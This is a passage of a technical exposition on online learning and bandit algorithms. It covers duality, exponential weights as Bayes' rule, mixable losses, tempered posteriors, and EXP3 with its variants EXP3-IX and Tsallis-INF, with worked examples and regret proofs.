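Loss vectors belong to the dual space because each one is a rule that turns a point p into a number, ℓ·p. Orabona compares adding a gradient to a point with adding pears to apples. The distinction is easy to miss in gradient descent because the gradient of ½‖p‖² is p itself. *Dual Averaging on Compactly-Supported Distributions* (2015) applies dual averaging, named for its running total of dual vectors, to a learner with a continuum of options.

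Mirror descent also passes through the dual space. It maps pₜ there with ∇F, subtracts ηℓₜ, and maps the result back with ∇F*. These two maps are the "mirrors" in its name. *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* (Lattimore and György, 2020) gives the conditions on F under which the maps undo each other. They may not do so at an edge of V, which is why mirror descent and follow-the-regularized-leader behaved differently in the earlier example on the interval from −1 to 1. In that example the running total reached 3, but ∇F*(3) = 1 and ∇F maps 1 back to 1, so mirror descent lost the excess.

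Duality also explains why a regularizer prevents jumps. With no regularizer on this interval, F is 0 and F*(θ) = |θ|, which has a kink at 0. As the running total crosses 0, the slope of F* jumps from −1 to 1, so follow-the-leader jumps from one end of the interval to the other. Adding ½x² smooths the kink. More generally, if F curves upward by at least λ in every direction, the curvature of F* is at most 1/λ, so a loss vector of length G moves the learner by at most ηG/λ. In Lattimore and György's version of the general regret bound, the stability term is the Bregman divergence of F* between the dual vectors before and after the step, divided by η.

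### Entropy with a prior

Let w be a prior over the K arms, with every w(a) positive, and take the Kullback-Leibler divergence from w as the regularizer. If w is uniform, this is negative entropy plus the constant ln K. The duality formula for entropy is

min over p of [L·p + KL(p, w)/η] = −(1/η) ln Σₐ w(a) exp(−ηL(a)),

and the distribution that attains the minimum is the reweighted prior

q(a) = w(a) exp(−ηL(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ_b w(b) exp(−ηL(b)).

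To prove it, take logarithms in the definition of q and solve for the loss:

L(a) = [ln w(a) − ln q(a) − ln Z]/η.

Substitute this into the objective. The terms with ln w(a) cancel, which leaves

L·p + KL(p, w)/η = KL(p, q)/η − (ln Z)/η.

The last term does not depend on p, and KL(p, q) is never negative and is zero only at p = q, so q is the unique minimizer. The formula also gives the convex conjugate F*(θ) = ln Σₐ w(a) exp(θ(a)), whose gradient is the rescaled set of weights. Orabona calls the identity the Donsker-Varadhan formula, and *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* (2009) calls q the Gibbs distribution.

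For example, let three arms have prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and total losses (3, 1, 2), with η = 0.5. Multiplying each prior probability by exp(−0.5 L(a)) gives about 0.112, 0.182 and 0.074. These sum to Z = 0.367, and dividing by Z gives q = (0.304, 0.496, 0.200). The table compares q with two other choices.

| Choice of p | Expected loss | KL(p, w)/η | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the prior | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
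| Put everything on arm 2 | 1.00 | 2.41 | 3.41 |
| Reweighted prior q | 1.81 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

The formula gives the same minimum directly, since −2 ln 0.367 is about 2.00. This value is a soft minimum of the losses. It approaches their prior average, 2.2, as η goes to 0, and the smallest loss, 1, as η grows. An arm gains probability exactly when its total loss is below the soft minimum. Arm 3's loss of 2 is very close to the soft minimum, so its probability stays at about 0.2.

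### Logarithmic loss turns the update into Bayes' rule

Now let the "arms" be hypotheses. In each round, hypothesis i gives every possible next observation y a probability Pᵢ(y), which may depend on earlier observations. Its logarithmic loss on the actual observation yₜ is −ln Pᵢ(yₜ), which is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 1/2, and about 4.6 for 0.01.

With η = 1, the factor exp(−loss) is Pᵢ(yₜ). So exponential weights multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observation, then rescales, which is Bayes' rule. After T rounds, exp(−L(i)) is the product of these probabilities, which is the likelihood of hypothesis i, and q is the posterior.

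The duality formula gives a second definition of the posterior, as the distribution that minimizes expected log loss plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) credits this definition to Bissiri and colleagues, who built on work by Zellner in 1988. The definition makes sense even if every hypothesis is false, provided one accepts the objective. With the Kullback-Leibler term, processing the data in two batches also gives the same posterior as processing it all at once. *Non-exponentially weighted aggregation* (2020) replaces Kullback-Leibler with other divergences, so the weights no longer fall exponentially with the losses.

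### A guarantee on every sequence

The Bayesian mixture predicts each observation with the posterior-weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) gives this procedure step by step as the Bayesian Algorithm. On every sequence of observations, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most ln(1/w(i)), where w(i) is the hypothesis's prior weight. To prove this, let Lₜ(i) be the total log loss of hypothesis i after t rounds, and let Zₜ = Σᵢ w(i) exp(−Lₜ(i)), so Z₀ = 1.

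1. Before round t, the posterior probability of hypothesis i is w(i) exp(−Lₜ₋₁(i)) / Zₜ₋₁.

2. The mixture's probability for yₜ is the sum over i of this posterior times Pᵢ(yₜ). Multiplying by Pᵢ(yₜ) turns exp(−Lₜ₋₁(i)) into exp(−Lₜ(i)), so the sum equals Zₜ/Zₜ₋₁.

3. In the product of these ratios over T rounds, everything cancels except Z_T. The mixture's total log loss is therefore −ln Z_T.

4. Z_T is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is at least w(i) exp(−L_T(i)). Taking −ln of both gives −ln Z_T ≤ L_T(i) + ln(1/w(i)).

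The derivation requires no assumptions about how the observations arise. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of the best one by at most ln 1,024 ≈ 6.93 for a sequence of any length. Over a million rounds, the excess averages less than 0.00001 per round.

No forecaster can guarantee a smaller excess for every set of 1,024 hypotheses. Suppose each hypothesis predicts a different string of ten bits with certainty. Any forecaster's probabilities for the 1,024 strings sum to 1, so it gives some string a probability of at most 1/1,024. If that string occurs, the forecaster's log loss is at least 6.93, while the hypothesis that predicted it has a loss of 0.

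The prior need not be uniform, and there can be infinitely many hypotheses. If hypothesis number i has prior 1/(i(i+1)), the priors sum to 1, and the excess over the thousandth hypothesis is at most 13.8. A hypothesis can also be a strategy that switches between simpler ones. With two forecasters and at most one switch in 1,000 rounds, there are 2,000 such strategies, and a uniform prior over them limits the excess to ln 2,000, or 7.6. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) derives its regret bounds this way, by reducing complicated strategies to a suitable prior over simple ones.

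With a continuous prior, each hypothesis has probability zero, so ln(1/w(i)) is infinite and the argument must change. For example, under a uniform prior over the success rate of an arm that pays 0 or 1, the mixture gives any particular sequence with k successes in n trials a probability of 1/[(n + 1)C(n, k)], where C(n, k) is the number of such sequences. A fixed rate gives all these sequences the same probability, so it can give each at most 1/C(n, k). The excess is therefore at most ln(n + 1), which grows very slowly with n.

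### Why other losses need a smaller learning rate

The proof works because the mixture's log loss in each round equals the soft minimum of the hypotheses' losses under the current weights. The Aggregating Algorithm, which Vovk introduced in 1990, extends it to other losses. A loss is η-mixable if, for every weighting of the hypotheses' forecasts, a single forecast exists whose loss is at most the soft minimum

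−(1/η) ln Σᵢ q(i) exp(−ηℓ(i)),

whatever the outcome turns out to be. The Aggregating Algorithm makes that forecast in each round. The same cancellation then shows that its total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most ln(1/w(i))/η. The Bayesian mixture is the special case of log loss and η = 1, as *An Identity for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2011) notes.

Squared error is mixable when forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. With η = 1/2, exp(−ηz²) is concave over the range of possible errors z, so the weighted average of the forecasts has a loss no larger than the soft minimum. With 1,024 hypotheses, the total excess squared error is at most 2 ln 1,024, or about 13.9. *AdaWeather* (2026) gives a version for probabilistic weather forecasts, in which each model's weight falls exponentially with a score measuring the gap between its predicted distribution and the observed value.

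These guarantees apply to one loss at a time, but users of the same forecast may care about different errors. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) constructs one forecaster that works for every mixable proper loss. A loss is proper if a forecaster minimizes its expected loss by stating its actual probabilities. The regret bound for all these losses together is of order T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, which is much larger than the bound for one of them.

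Absolute error is not mixable for any η. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses forecast 0 and 1, and the outcome will be 0 or 1. One hypothesis will have loss 0 and the other loss 1, so the soft minimum is −(1/η) ln(½ + ½exp(−η)), which is always below 1/2 (0.38 for η = 1). A forecast of x has loss x or 1 − x, and the larger of these is at least 1/2. The environment can therefore always make the learner lose more than the soft minimum, by about η/8 per round for small η.

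By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, the gap is also at most η/8 for arbitrary losses in [0,1] when the learner draws an arm from its current weights. With a uniform prior, summing the gaps over T rounds gives the earlier regret bound for exponential weights, (ln K)/η + ηT/8. If η stays fixed, the last term grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret on some sequences, including the alternating losses on which follow-the-leader fails. The bound grows like √T only if η shrinks like 1/√T.

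With such an η, the update is a tempered version of Bayes' rule. If exp(−ℓ) is the likelihood, exponential weights raises it to the power η, multiplies it by the prior and rescales. For 1,024 arms and 10,000 rounds, the η that minimizes the bound is about 0.074. If one arm's loss in a round is 1 higher than another's, its weight relative to that arm falls by 7 percent, compared with 63 percent at η = 1. Each round is therefore weak evidence, so the environment cannot change the learner's weights much with a single loss.

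A learner with a prior over whole tables of losses can use an untempered Bayesian update instead. Zimmert and Lattimore analyze a learner that plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best arm over the whole game. Its Bayesian regret satisfies the mirror descent bound for every regularizer and every η, although the algorithm uses neither. The proof works because the next round's posterior probabilities equal the current ones in expectation, so the total expected divergence between successive posteriors is at most the range of F. This guarantee holds on average over the learner's prior, whereas the tempered update has a guarantee on every table.

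### When no hypothesis is true

When one hypothesis is true, the log-loss bound also limits how far the mixture's forecasts can be from the true probabilities. In each round, the mixture's expected excess log loss over the true hypothesis is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the mixture's. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the expected sum of these divergences over the whole game is at most ln 1,024 ≈ 6.93, so in a long game the forecasts must be close to the truth in almost every round. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) uses a similar guarantee. It shows that, when a finite set of N models includes the true one, the Aggregating Algorithm keeps the total estimation error below 2 ln(N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.

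When no hypothesis is true, the bound still limits the excess log loss over the best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may predict poorly, and another may lead to better decisions. Suppose a coin comes up heads in 70 of 100 rounds. Hypothesis A gives heads a probability of 0.45, and hypothesis B gives it 0.99. A's average log loss is 0.74 and B's is 1.39, because B's log loss is 4.6 on each tail. From equal priors, the posterior odds after 100 rounds are about e^65 to 1 in favor of A. A learner who then bets on the side the posterior makes likelier will choose tails. If the coin keeps landing heads at the same rate, the learner will be wrong 70 percent of the time, while betting with B would be wrong 30 percent of the time.

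Tempering does not fix this, since the odds are still over 600 to 1 for A with η = 0.1. More generally, according to *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026), the ordinary and tempered posteriors converge on the same hypotheses if they converge at all, even when no hypothesis is true. Exceptions are possible when the conditions for convergence hold only at small learning rates. For a fixed set of hypotheses and steady data, the posteriors converge on the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Jewson points out that outliers can strongly affect which hypotheses those are, because the log loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation goes to 0.

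Scoring the hypotheses by wrong bets fixes the example. Exponential weights on that loss, with the η for two arms and 100 rounds, ends with odds of about 12,000 to 1 for B. Its expected number of wrong bets is at most 35.9, whatever the order of heads and tails. Statisticians call a posterior that replaces log loss with another loss a Gibbs posterior. Jewson cites a 2008 proof by Jiang and Tanner that using misclassification error as the loss improves predictions when a logistic regression model is wrong.

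A low excess log loss also doesn't guarantee that the posterior's uncertainty is correct. Suppose a statistician assumes that observations vary around an unknown mean with variance 1, but the actual variance is 4. After 100 observations and with a flat prior, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the average of the observations has a standard deviation of 0.2. A 95 percent credible interval then contains the mean only about 67 percent of the time. More data shrinks both standard deviations by the same factor, so the 67 percent doesn't change.

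Tempering helps here because η = 1/4 doubles the posterior's standard deviation to the correct 0.2. Statisticians therefore often choose η to calibrate uncertainty, whereas online learning theorists choose it based on T and the range of the losses. With several unknown parameters, a single η usually cannot correct every standard deviation. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) instead adjusts draws from the posterior so that, with enough data, the reported uncertainty no longer depends on η.

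It is hard to choose a good η from data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a result that, as long as η stays bounded, the predictions of a tempered posterior converge to those of the single best-fitting parameter as the sample grows. With large samples, predictions therefore reveal little about η. One proposal is to choose η by checking whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the Gaussian linear model this check cannot distinguish between learning rates at any sample size.

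The log-loss guarantee covers only the observations the learner sees. The earlier learner that assumed fixed success rates and settled on the wrong arm saw 96 rewards from arm 1 and 4 from arm 2. Its total log loss on these 100 rewards exceeds that of the best pair of fixed rates by at most ln 97 + ln 5, about 6.2. Its predictions were therefore nearly as good as its model allowed, but this did not stop its regret from growing, because the log loss excludes the rewards the learner never saw.

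## How does EXP3 learn when it sees only the reward of the arm it played?

Exponential weights needs the loss of every arm in every round, but a learner with bandit feedback sees only the loss of the arm it played. EXP3 uses that one loss to estimate the loss of every arm, then runs exponential weights on the estimates. Auer and colleagues introduced the algorithm, whose name is short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation".

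### Importance weighting

Suppose a learner simply recorded a loss of 0 for every arm it did not play. It would then underestimate the losses of the arms it rarely plays. If two arms both lose 1 in every round and the learner plays arm 1 nine times out of ten, arm 1's recorded total grows nine times as fast as arm 2's, although the arms are equally bad. Importance weighting corrects this by dividing the observed loss by the probability of having observed it:

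ℓ̂ₜ(a) = ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a) if a is the arm Aₜ that the learner played, and 0 otherwise.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Given everything that happened before round t, the learner plays arm a with probability pₜ(a), so

E[ℓ̂ₜ(a)] = pₜ(a) · ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a) + (1 − pₜ(a)) · 0 = ℓₜ(a).

The proof assumes that pₜ(a) is positive, which exponential weights guarantees, and that the environment fixes ℓₜ before the learner draws its arm. An adaptive adversary satisfies the second condition because it reacts only to earlier draws.

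A single estimate can be far off. If EXP3 plays an arm with probability 0.1 and the arm's loss is 0.6, the estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The average of its square is ℓₜ(a)²/pₜ(a), which is 3.6 here and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

### The algorithm and three rounds by hand

```
input: number of arms K, number of rounds T, learning rate η
L̂(a) ← 0 for every arm a
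for t = 1, 2, …, T:
    p(a) ← exp(−η·L̂(a)) / Σ_b exp(−η·L̂(b)) for every arm a
    draw an arm A from p, play it, and observe its loss ℓ
    L̂(A) ← L̂(A) + ℓ / p(A)
```

The table follows EXP3 with two arms and η = 0.5. The second column lists the losses of both arms, but the learner sees only the loss of the arm it draws.

| Round | True losses | Probabilities | Arm drawn | Estimated loss of that arm | Estimated totals afterwards |
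|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.500, 0.500 | 1 | 0.8/0.500 = 1.60 | 1.60, 0 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.310, 0.690 | 2 | 0.5/0.690 = 0.72 | 1.60, 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.392, 0.608 | 1 | 0.2/0.392 = 0.51 | 2.11, 0.72 |

For round 2, arm 1's weight is exp(−0.5 × 1.6) = 0.449 and arm 2's is 1, so arm 1's probability is 0.449/1.449 = 0.310. After round 3 the probabilities are 0.333 and 0.667.

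Arm 1's probability drops in round 3 although its loss of 0.2 was the smallest the learner had seen. Estimated losses are never negative, so playing an arm never raises its probability. An arm gains probability only when the learner plays another arm and incurs a loss. This keeps the learner from settling on an arm merely because it has played that arm often.

The estimates are also poor after three rounds. They put arm 2 ahead by 1.39, although arm 1 has lost slightly less (1.6 against 1.7). They are correct only on average over the learner's draws, and with other draws the learner would have favored arm 1.

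### The regret bound

For exponential weights, the sharper form of the general regret bound weights each squared loss by the probability of the arm. It holds for any nonnegative loss vectors, however large, so it also holds for the estimates. For every fixed arm u,

Σₜ [Σₐ pₜ(a) ℓ̂ₜ(a) − ℓ̂ₜ(u)] ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a) ℓ̂ₜ(a)².

We now take the average of each part over the learner's draws.

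1. The sum Σₐ pₜ(a) ℓ̂ₜ(a) has only one term that is not 0, the one for the arm played. There the probability cancels, which leaves ℓₜ(Aₜ), the learner's actual loss.

2. The average of ℓ̂ₜ(u) is ℓₜ(u), because the estimate is unbiased.

3. In the last sum, arm a contributes pₜ(a) · ℓₜ(a)²/pₜ(a)² = ℓₜ(a)²/pₜ(a) if the learner plays it, and the learner does so with probability pₜ(a). Its average contribution is therefore ℓₜ(a)², which is at most 1. The K arms together contribute at most K per round.

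The result is

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

The two terms are equal at η = √(2 ln K / (KT)), which gives

expected regret ≤ √(2KT ln K).

Neu's *Easiness in Bandits* gives the same derivation in two lines, and Zimmert and Lattimore get the same bound by treating EXP3 as mirror descent.

The factor K comes from the third step. When the learner sees every loss, Σₐ pₜ(a) ℓₜ(a)² is at most 1 because the probabilities sum to 1. With importance weighting, the average squared estimate for an arm is ℓₜ(a)²/pₜ(a). Multiplying by pₜ(a) leaves ℓₜ(a)², however rarely the learner plays that arm, so the sum over arms can be as large as K. For example, with ten equally likely arms that all have a loss of 1, the arm played gets an estimate of 10, and its weighted square is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

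Squared distance would do much worse as a regularizer here. It gives every arm's squared estimated loss the same weight, so its stability term would contain ℓₜ(a)²/pₜ(a), which can become very large when pₜ(a) is tiny.

For K = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 679, with η ≈ 0.0068. When the learner saw all losses, the bound was 107, with η about 0.043. The bound is now larger by a factor of √10 because the learner sees only the loss of the arm it played, and by another factor of 2 because the derivation above does not subtract 1/2 from every loss, as the derivation of the 107 bound does.

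One can also guess the √K factor from the amount of data. A learner that spreads its plays evenly sees each arm's loss in T/K rounds, so its error in estimating an arm's average loss is about √K times as large as if it had seen that loss in all T rounds.

If the learner doesn't know T, it can use η = √(ln K / (Kt)) in round t. The bound becomes 2√(KT ln K), which is 960 in the example.

The same method works when the learner wants to compete with N experts, which are strategies that each recommend a probability for every arm in every round. Treating each expert as an arm would replace K with N in the bound. Auer and colleagues' algorithm EXP4 instead uses the observed loss to estimate the losses of all experts that gave the played arm some probability. It keeps one weight per expert, so ln K becomes ln N, but the estimates still concern only K arms. Its regret is of order √(KT ln N). With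 ten arms, 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the version without forced exploration has a bound of √(2KT ln N), or about 1,175. Treating the 1,000 experts as arms would give a bound of about 11,750, which is more than the learner could lose.

### The version of 2002

The EXP3 of Auer and colleagues differs in two ways. It works with rewards, so an arm's weight grows when the learner observes a reward. And it mixes in uniform exploration:

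pₜ(a) = (1 − γ) wₜ(a)/Σ_b wₜ(b) + γ/K,

where wₜ(a) is the arm's weight and γ is the share of rounds in which the learner picks an arm uniformly at random.

With rewards, the learner needs some safeguard such as exploration, because playing an arm can only raise its weight and the learner could keep reinforcing an early favorite. Auer and colleagues give the example of a good arm whose first rewards are low, so the learner stops playing it and never sees its later, larger rewards. Their proof also relies on exploration. It approximates the exponential of the estimated reward by a quadratic, which works only if the exponent is at most 1. Exploration ensures this by keeping every probability at least γ/K, so that no estimate exceeds K/γ. With losses, the exponent is negative, and exp(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2 holds for every z ≥ 0, so the proof needs no limit on the estimates.

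The 2002 bound on the expected regret is (e − 1)γG + (K ln K)/γ, where G is the total reward of the best arm. With G = T and the γ that minimizes the bound, it is 2.63 √(KT ln K). In the running example, that is 1,262 instead of 679. The value of γ is 0.037, so the learner picks an arm uniformly at random in about 366 of the 10,000 rounds. If nine of the ten arms are bad, about 330 of these rounds go to bad arms, even if the learner identified the best arm early on. In *Explore no more* (2015), Neu credits the smaller constant, √2, to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012).

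The 2002 bound depends on G instead of T, so it shrinks when the best arm earns little. Neu points out in his tutorial that for most purposes this is the opposite of what we want, since the guarantee is strong only when the best arm does badly. A bound that shrinks when the best arm loses little is harder to prove.

### No learner can avoid √(KT)

Auer and colleagues prove their lower bound of √(KT)/20 with an environment in which one arm is better than the rest by a margin of order √(K/T), too small to detect reliably in T rounds. The margin depends on K because distinguishing a fair coin from one with bias ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, and a bandit learner has only about T/K plays per arm. With full information, the learner sees every arm's reward in every round and can detect a margin of order √((ln K)/T), which is why its regret grows only with √(ln K).

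The lower bound √(KT)/20 has a very small constant. For K = 10 and T = 10,000 it is about 16, whereas fair coins already force a regret of about 77 on any learner, even one that sees all losses. It exceeds the fair-coin bound only when there are about a thousand arms or more. It matters because it grows as √K, which rules out any bandit algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically with the number of arms. It is a factor of √(ln K) below the upper bound for EXP3, a gap that Auer and colleagues listed as an open problem.

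### Tsallis entropy removes the logarithm

The gap comes from EXP3, not from the lower bound. Neu's tutorial cites a proof by Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi that EXP3 cannot get rid of the ln K. A different regularizer can. Take

F(p) = −2 Σₐ √p(a),

the negative 1/2-Tsallis entropy (up to a constant), named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis. Follow-the-regularized-leader and mirror descent work as before, with the same importance-weighted estimates. We need the range of F and its stability term.

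1. At the uniform distribution F is −2√K, and at a corner it is −2. The range is therefore at most 2√K.

2. The second derivative of −2√p is ½p^(−3/2). In the stability term, the weight on arm a's squared estimate is the inverse of this curvature, 2p(a)^(3/2), and the whole term is η Σₐ pₜ(a)^(3/2) ℓ̂ₜ(a)².

3. The average of ℓ̂ₜ(a)² is ℓₜ(a)²/pₜ(a), so the average stability term is η Σₐ √pₜ(a) ℓₜ(a)². The sum of the square roots of K probabilities is at most √K, which it reaches when they are all equal. The term is therefore at most η√K per round.

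The bound is 2√K/η + η√K·T, and with η = √(2/T) it becomes √(8KT). For either regularizer, what matters is the product of the range and the stability term:

| Regularizer | Range | Stability per round, divided by η | Product | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy (EXP3) | ln K | K/2 | (K ln K)/2 | √(2KT ln K) |
| Tsallis entropy | 2√K | √K | 2K | √(8KT) |

Tsallis entropy has a larger range, but unlikely arms add much less to its stability term.

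Zimmert and Lattimore reduce the constant by subtracting 1/2 from the observed loss before dividing by the probability, then adding 1/2 to the estimate of every arm. They keep the ordinary estimate for arms with a probability below η². The estimate is still unbiased, but the number divided by the probability lies between −1/2 and 1/2 instead of 0 and 1, so its square is at most 1/4. This halves the leading term, and the regret is at most √(2KT) + 48K. In their test with five arms, where one arm had an average loss of 0.45 and the other four had 0.55, the change cut the regret by about half over 100 runs.

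The bound √(8KT) is smaller than EXP3's √(2KT ln K) only when there are at least 55 arms. The bound √(2KT) + 48K is smaller only in long games. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, it is 447 + 480 = 927, compared with 679 for EXP3. It becomes smaller than EXP3's at about 43,000 rounds, and at a million rounds it is about 4,950, compared with 6,790.

Tsallis entropy also gives apparently bad arms more probability than EXP3 does. Setting the slope of the objective to the same value for every arm gives pₜ(a) = 1/(η²(L̂(a) + c)²), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. When one arm has nearly all the probability, an arm whose estimated total loss is larger by D has a probability of about 1/(1 + ηD)², while EXP3 would give it exp(−ηD). At ηD = 10, these are about 0.8 percent and 0.005 percent. The learner therefore still samples apparently bad arms occasionally, which helps when the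 rewards are random.

### Large regret in single runs

The bounds above are averages over the learner's own random draws, so a learner can satisfy them while doing better than the best fixed arm in many runs and much worse in a few. In EXP3, the bad runs come from dividing by small probabilities.

Suppose that η = 0.0068, as in the running example, that every arm is losing 1 per round, and that one arm's probability has fallen to 1 percent. If the learner happens to draw this arm three times in quick succession, its estimated losses are about 100, 196 and 740, and its probability falls to 0.5 percent, then to 0.14 percent, then to about 1 in 110,000. If the arm loses 0 from then on while all others keep losing 1, the learner needs about 1,700 rounds to return to it and loses 1 in almost all of them. Without the three draws, it would have needed about 680 rounds. Such runs are rare, and the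 far more common runs in which the learner does not draw the arm offset them on average.

Auer and colleagues roughly calculate how bad this can get for their version. The variance of a single estimate can be of order √T, so the total over T rounds can be of order T^(3/2). The standard deviation, and possibly the regret, is then of order T^(3/4). For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, while √T is 1,000.

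The bound has a second limitation when the adversary is adaptive. It compares the learner with each fixed arm on average. Against an oblivious adversary, the best arm is the same in every run, so the bound also holds for the expected hindsight regret. Against an adaptive adversary, the best arm can depend on the learner's draws and so differ between runs. The bound then covers only what Neu calls pseudo-regret, which averages each arm's total over the draws before picking the best arm.

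Auer and colleagues solve both problems with an algorithm called EXP3.P, which keeps the uniform exploration and adds a bonus to every arm's estimated reward. The bonus is larger for arms that the learner rarely plays, so that with high probability no arm's estimated total reward falls far below its true total. For any chosen δ, the algorithm's regret is of order √(KT ln(KT/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Researchers came to believe that such a guarantee requires forced exploration, typically of order √(KT) uniform draws.

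Neu's 2015 paper refutes this. He uses a loss estimate that he and three colleagues had proposed a year earlier for a related problem:

ℓ̃ₜ(a) = ℓₜ(a)/(pₜ(a) + γ) if a = Aₜ, and 0 otherwise.

Here γ is a small positive number, and Neu recommends γ = η/2. The rest of EXP3 stays the same, with no rounds of uniform exploration. He calls the technique implicit exploration and the algorithm EXP3-IX. The estimate is slightly too low on average, by a factor of pₜ(a)/(pₜ(a) + γ), which makes rarely played arms look a little better than they are. But no estimate exceeds 1/γ, so with γ = η/2 one draw can reduce an arm's weight by at most a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. EXP3 has no such limit. In the example with three unlucky draws, the arm's probability falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent instead of 1 in 110,000, and the learner returns to it after about 1,000 rounds instead of 1,700.

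The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's estimated total exceeds its true total by at most ln(K/δ)/(2γ).

1. Because losses are at most 1, ℓ̃ₜ(a) is at most ℓₜ(a)/(pₜ(a) + γℓₜ(a)) for the arm played. The inequality z/(1 + z/2) ≤ ln(1 + z), with z = 2γℓ̂ₜ(a), then gives ℓ̃ₜ(a) ≤ ln(1 + 2γℓ̂ₜ(a))/(2γ).

2. Hence exp(2γℓ̃ₜ(a)) ≤ 1 + 2γℓ̂ₜ(a). The ordinary estimate ℓ̂ₜ(a) is unbiased, so the average of the right side is 1 + 2γℓₜ(a), which is at most exp(2γℓₜ(a)).

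3. It follows that exp(2γ(ℓ̃ₜ(a) − ℓₜ(a))) is at most 1 on average in every round, whatever happened before. The product of these factors over T rounds is therefore also at most 1 on average.

4. A nonnegative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K (Markov's inequality). Taking logarithms gives the claim for one arm, and adding the K failure probabilities gives it for all arms at once.

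This prevents the learner from greatly underestimating the best arm, as happened in the bad runs of EXP3. The learner may still overestimate an arm, but this adds little regret because it then plays the arm and sees its actual reward.

With η = 2γ = √(2 ln K / (KT)), the regret in a single run is at most

2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is twice the bound for EXP3, because the downward bias and the possible error in the best arm's estimate each add about half of that bound. For K = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the total is about 2,920. The learner does not need to know δ, so the guarantee holds for every confidence level at once. If it fixes δ = 0.01 beforehand and tunes η and γ to it, the bound is about 2,350, while the best earlier bound would have been about 4,280.

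Neu also tested the algorithms on ten arms over a million rounds. Eight arms had an average loss of 0.5 and the ninth had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, so a learner that had stopped playing it would have high regret. He ran each algorithm 50 times with learning rates from a hundredth to a hundred times the recommended value. EXP3-IX had much lower regret than EXP3.P, and after the change it was much less sensitive to the learning rate than EXP3. In several of his experiments, the algorithms with implicit exploration drew every arm roughly √T times, although nothing in them requires it. Neu left open whether near-optimal regret is possible with fewer draws.

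### Algorithms for both random and adversarial rewards

If each arm's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret can grow much more slowly than √T. Let Δ(a) be the gap between the average loss of arm a and that of the best arm. Good algorithms for this case have regret of order Σₐ (ln T)/Δ(a), summed over all arms but the best. With ten arms and nine gaps of 0.1, this sum is about 1,240 for a million rounds, while √(KT) is about 3,160. For 10,000 rounds the sum is 829 and √(KT) is 316, so the logarithmic rate helps only when the game is long or the gaps are large. Algorithms built for fixed distributions, such as UCB1, can have almost linear regret against an adversary.

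A best-of-both-worlds algorithm has regret of roughly √(KT) on every sequence and logarithmic regret on random losses, without being told in advance which kind it will get. Bubeck and Slivkins built the first one in 2012. According to Neu's tutorial, it starts by treating the losses as random, keeps testing whether they are, and switches to EXP3 if the test fails. Its regret on random losses is of order (ln T)². In 2014 Seldin and Slivkins dropped the test and added a little exploration to EXP3, separately for each arm, just enough to keep the estimated gaps close to the true ones. Their algorithm, EXP3++, has regret of at most 4√(KT ln K) on every sequence and of order (ln T)³ on random losses.

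Zimmert and Seldin's *Tsallis-INF* (2018) needs neither a test nor extra exploration. It is follow-the-regularized-leader with 1/2-Tsallis entropy and a learning rate proportional to 1/√t. It does well on random losses roughly because the probabilities of bad arms decline slowly. After t rounds, a bad arm's total loss is about tΔ larger than the best arm's. With η = 1/√t, its probability is then about 1/(ηtΔ)² = 1/(tΔ²). Each play adds Δ to the expected regret, so round t adds about 1/(tΔ), and the total over T rounds is about (ln T)/Δ. Under EXP3 with the same learning rate, the probability would be exp(−√t·Δ), and the learner would play the arm so rarely that its importance-weighted loss estimate would become unreliable.

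The proof starts from a regret bound that leaves out the best arm a*:

regret ≤ C Σₜ Σ_{a ≠ a*} E[√(pₜ(a)/t)],

where C is a constant. Leaving out the best arm matters because its probability approaches 1, and its term alone would add up to about 2C√T. One can leave it out because adding the same number to every arm's loss doesn't change the learner's choices. If the learner nearly always plays one arm, the loss of that arm is therefore almost irrelevant, and only the small probabilities of the other arms matter. Two results follow from the same inequality.

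1. On any sequence, the sum of the K − 1 square roots √pₜ(a) is at most √(K − 1), and the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T. The regret is at most 2C√((K − 1)T).

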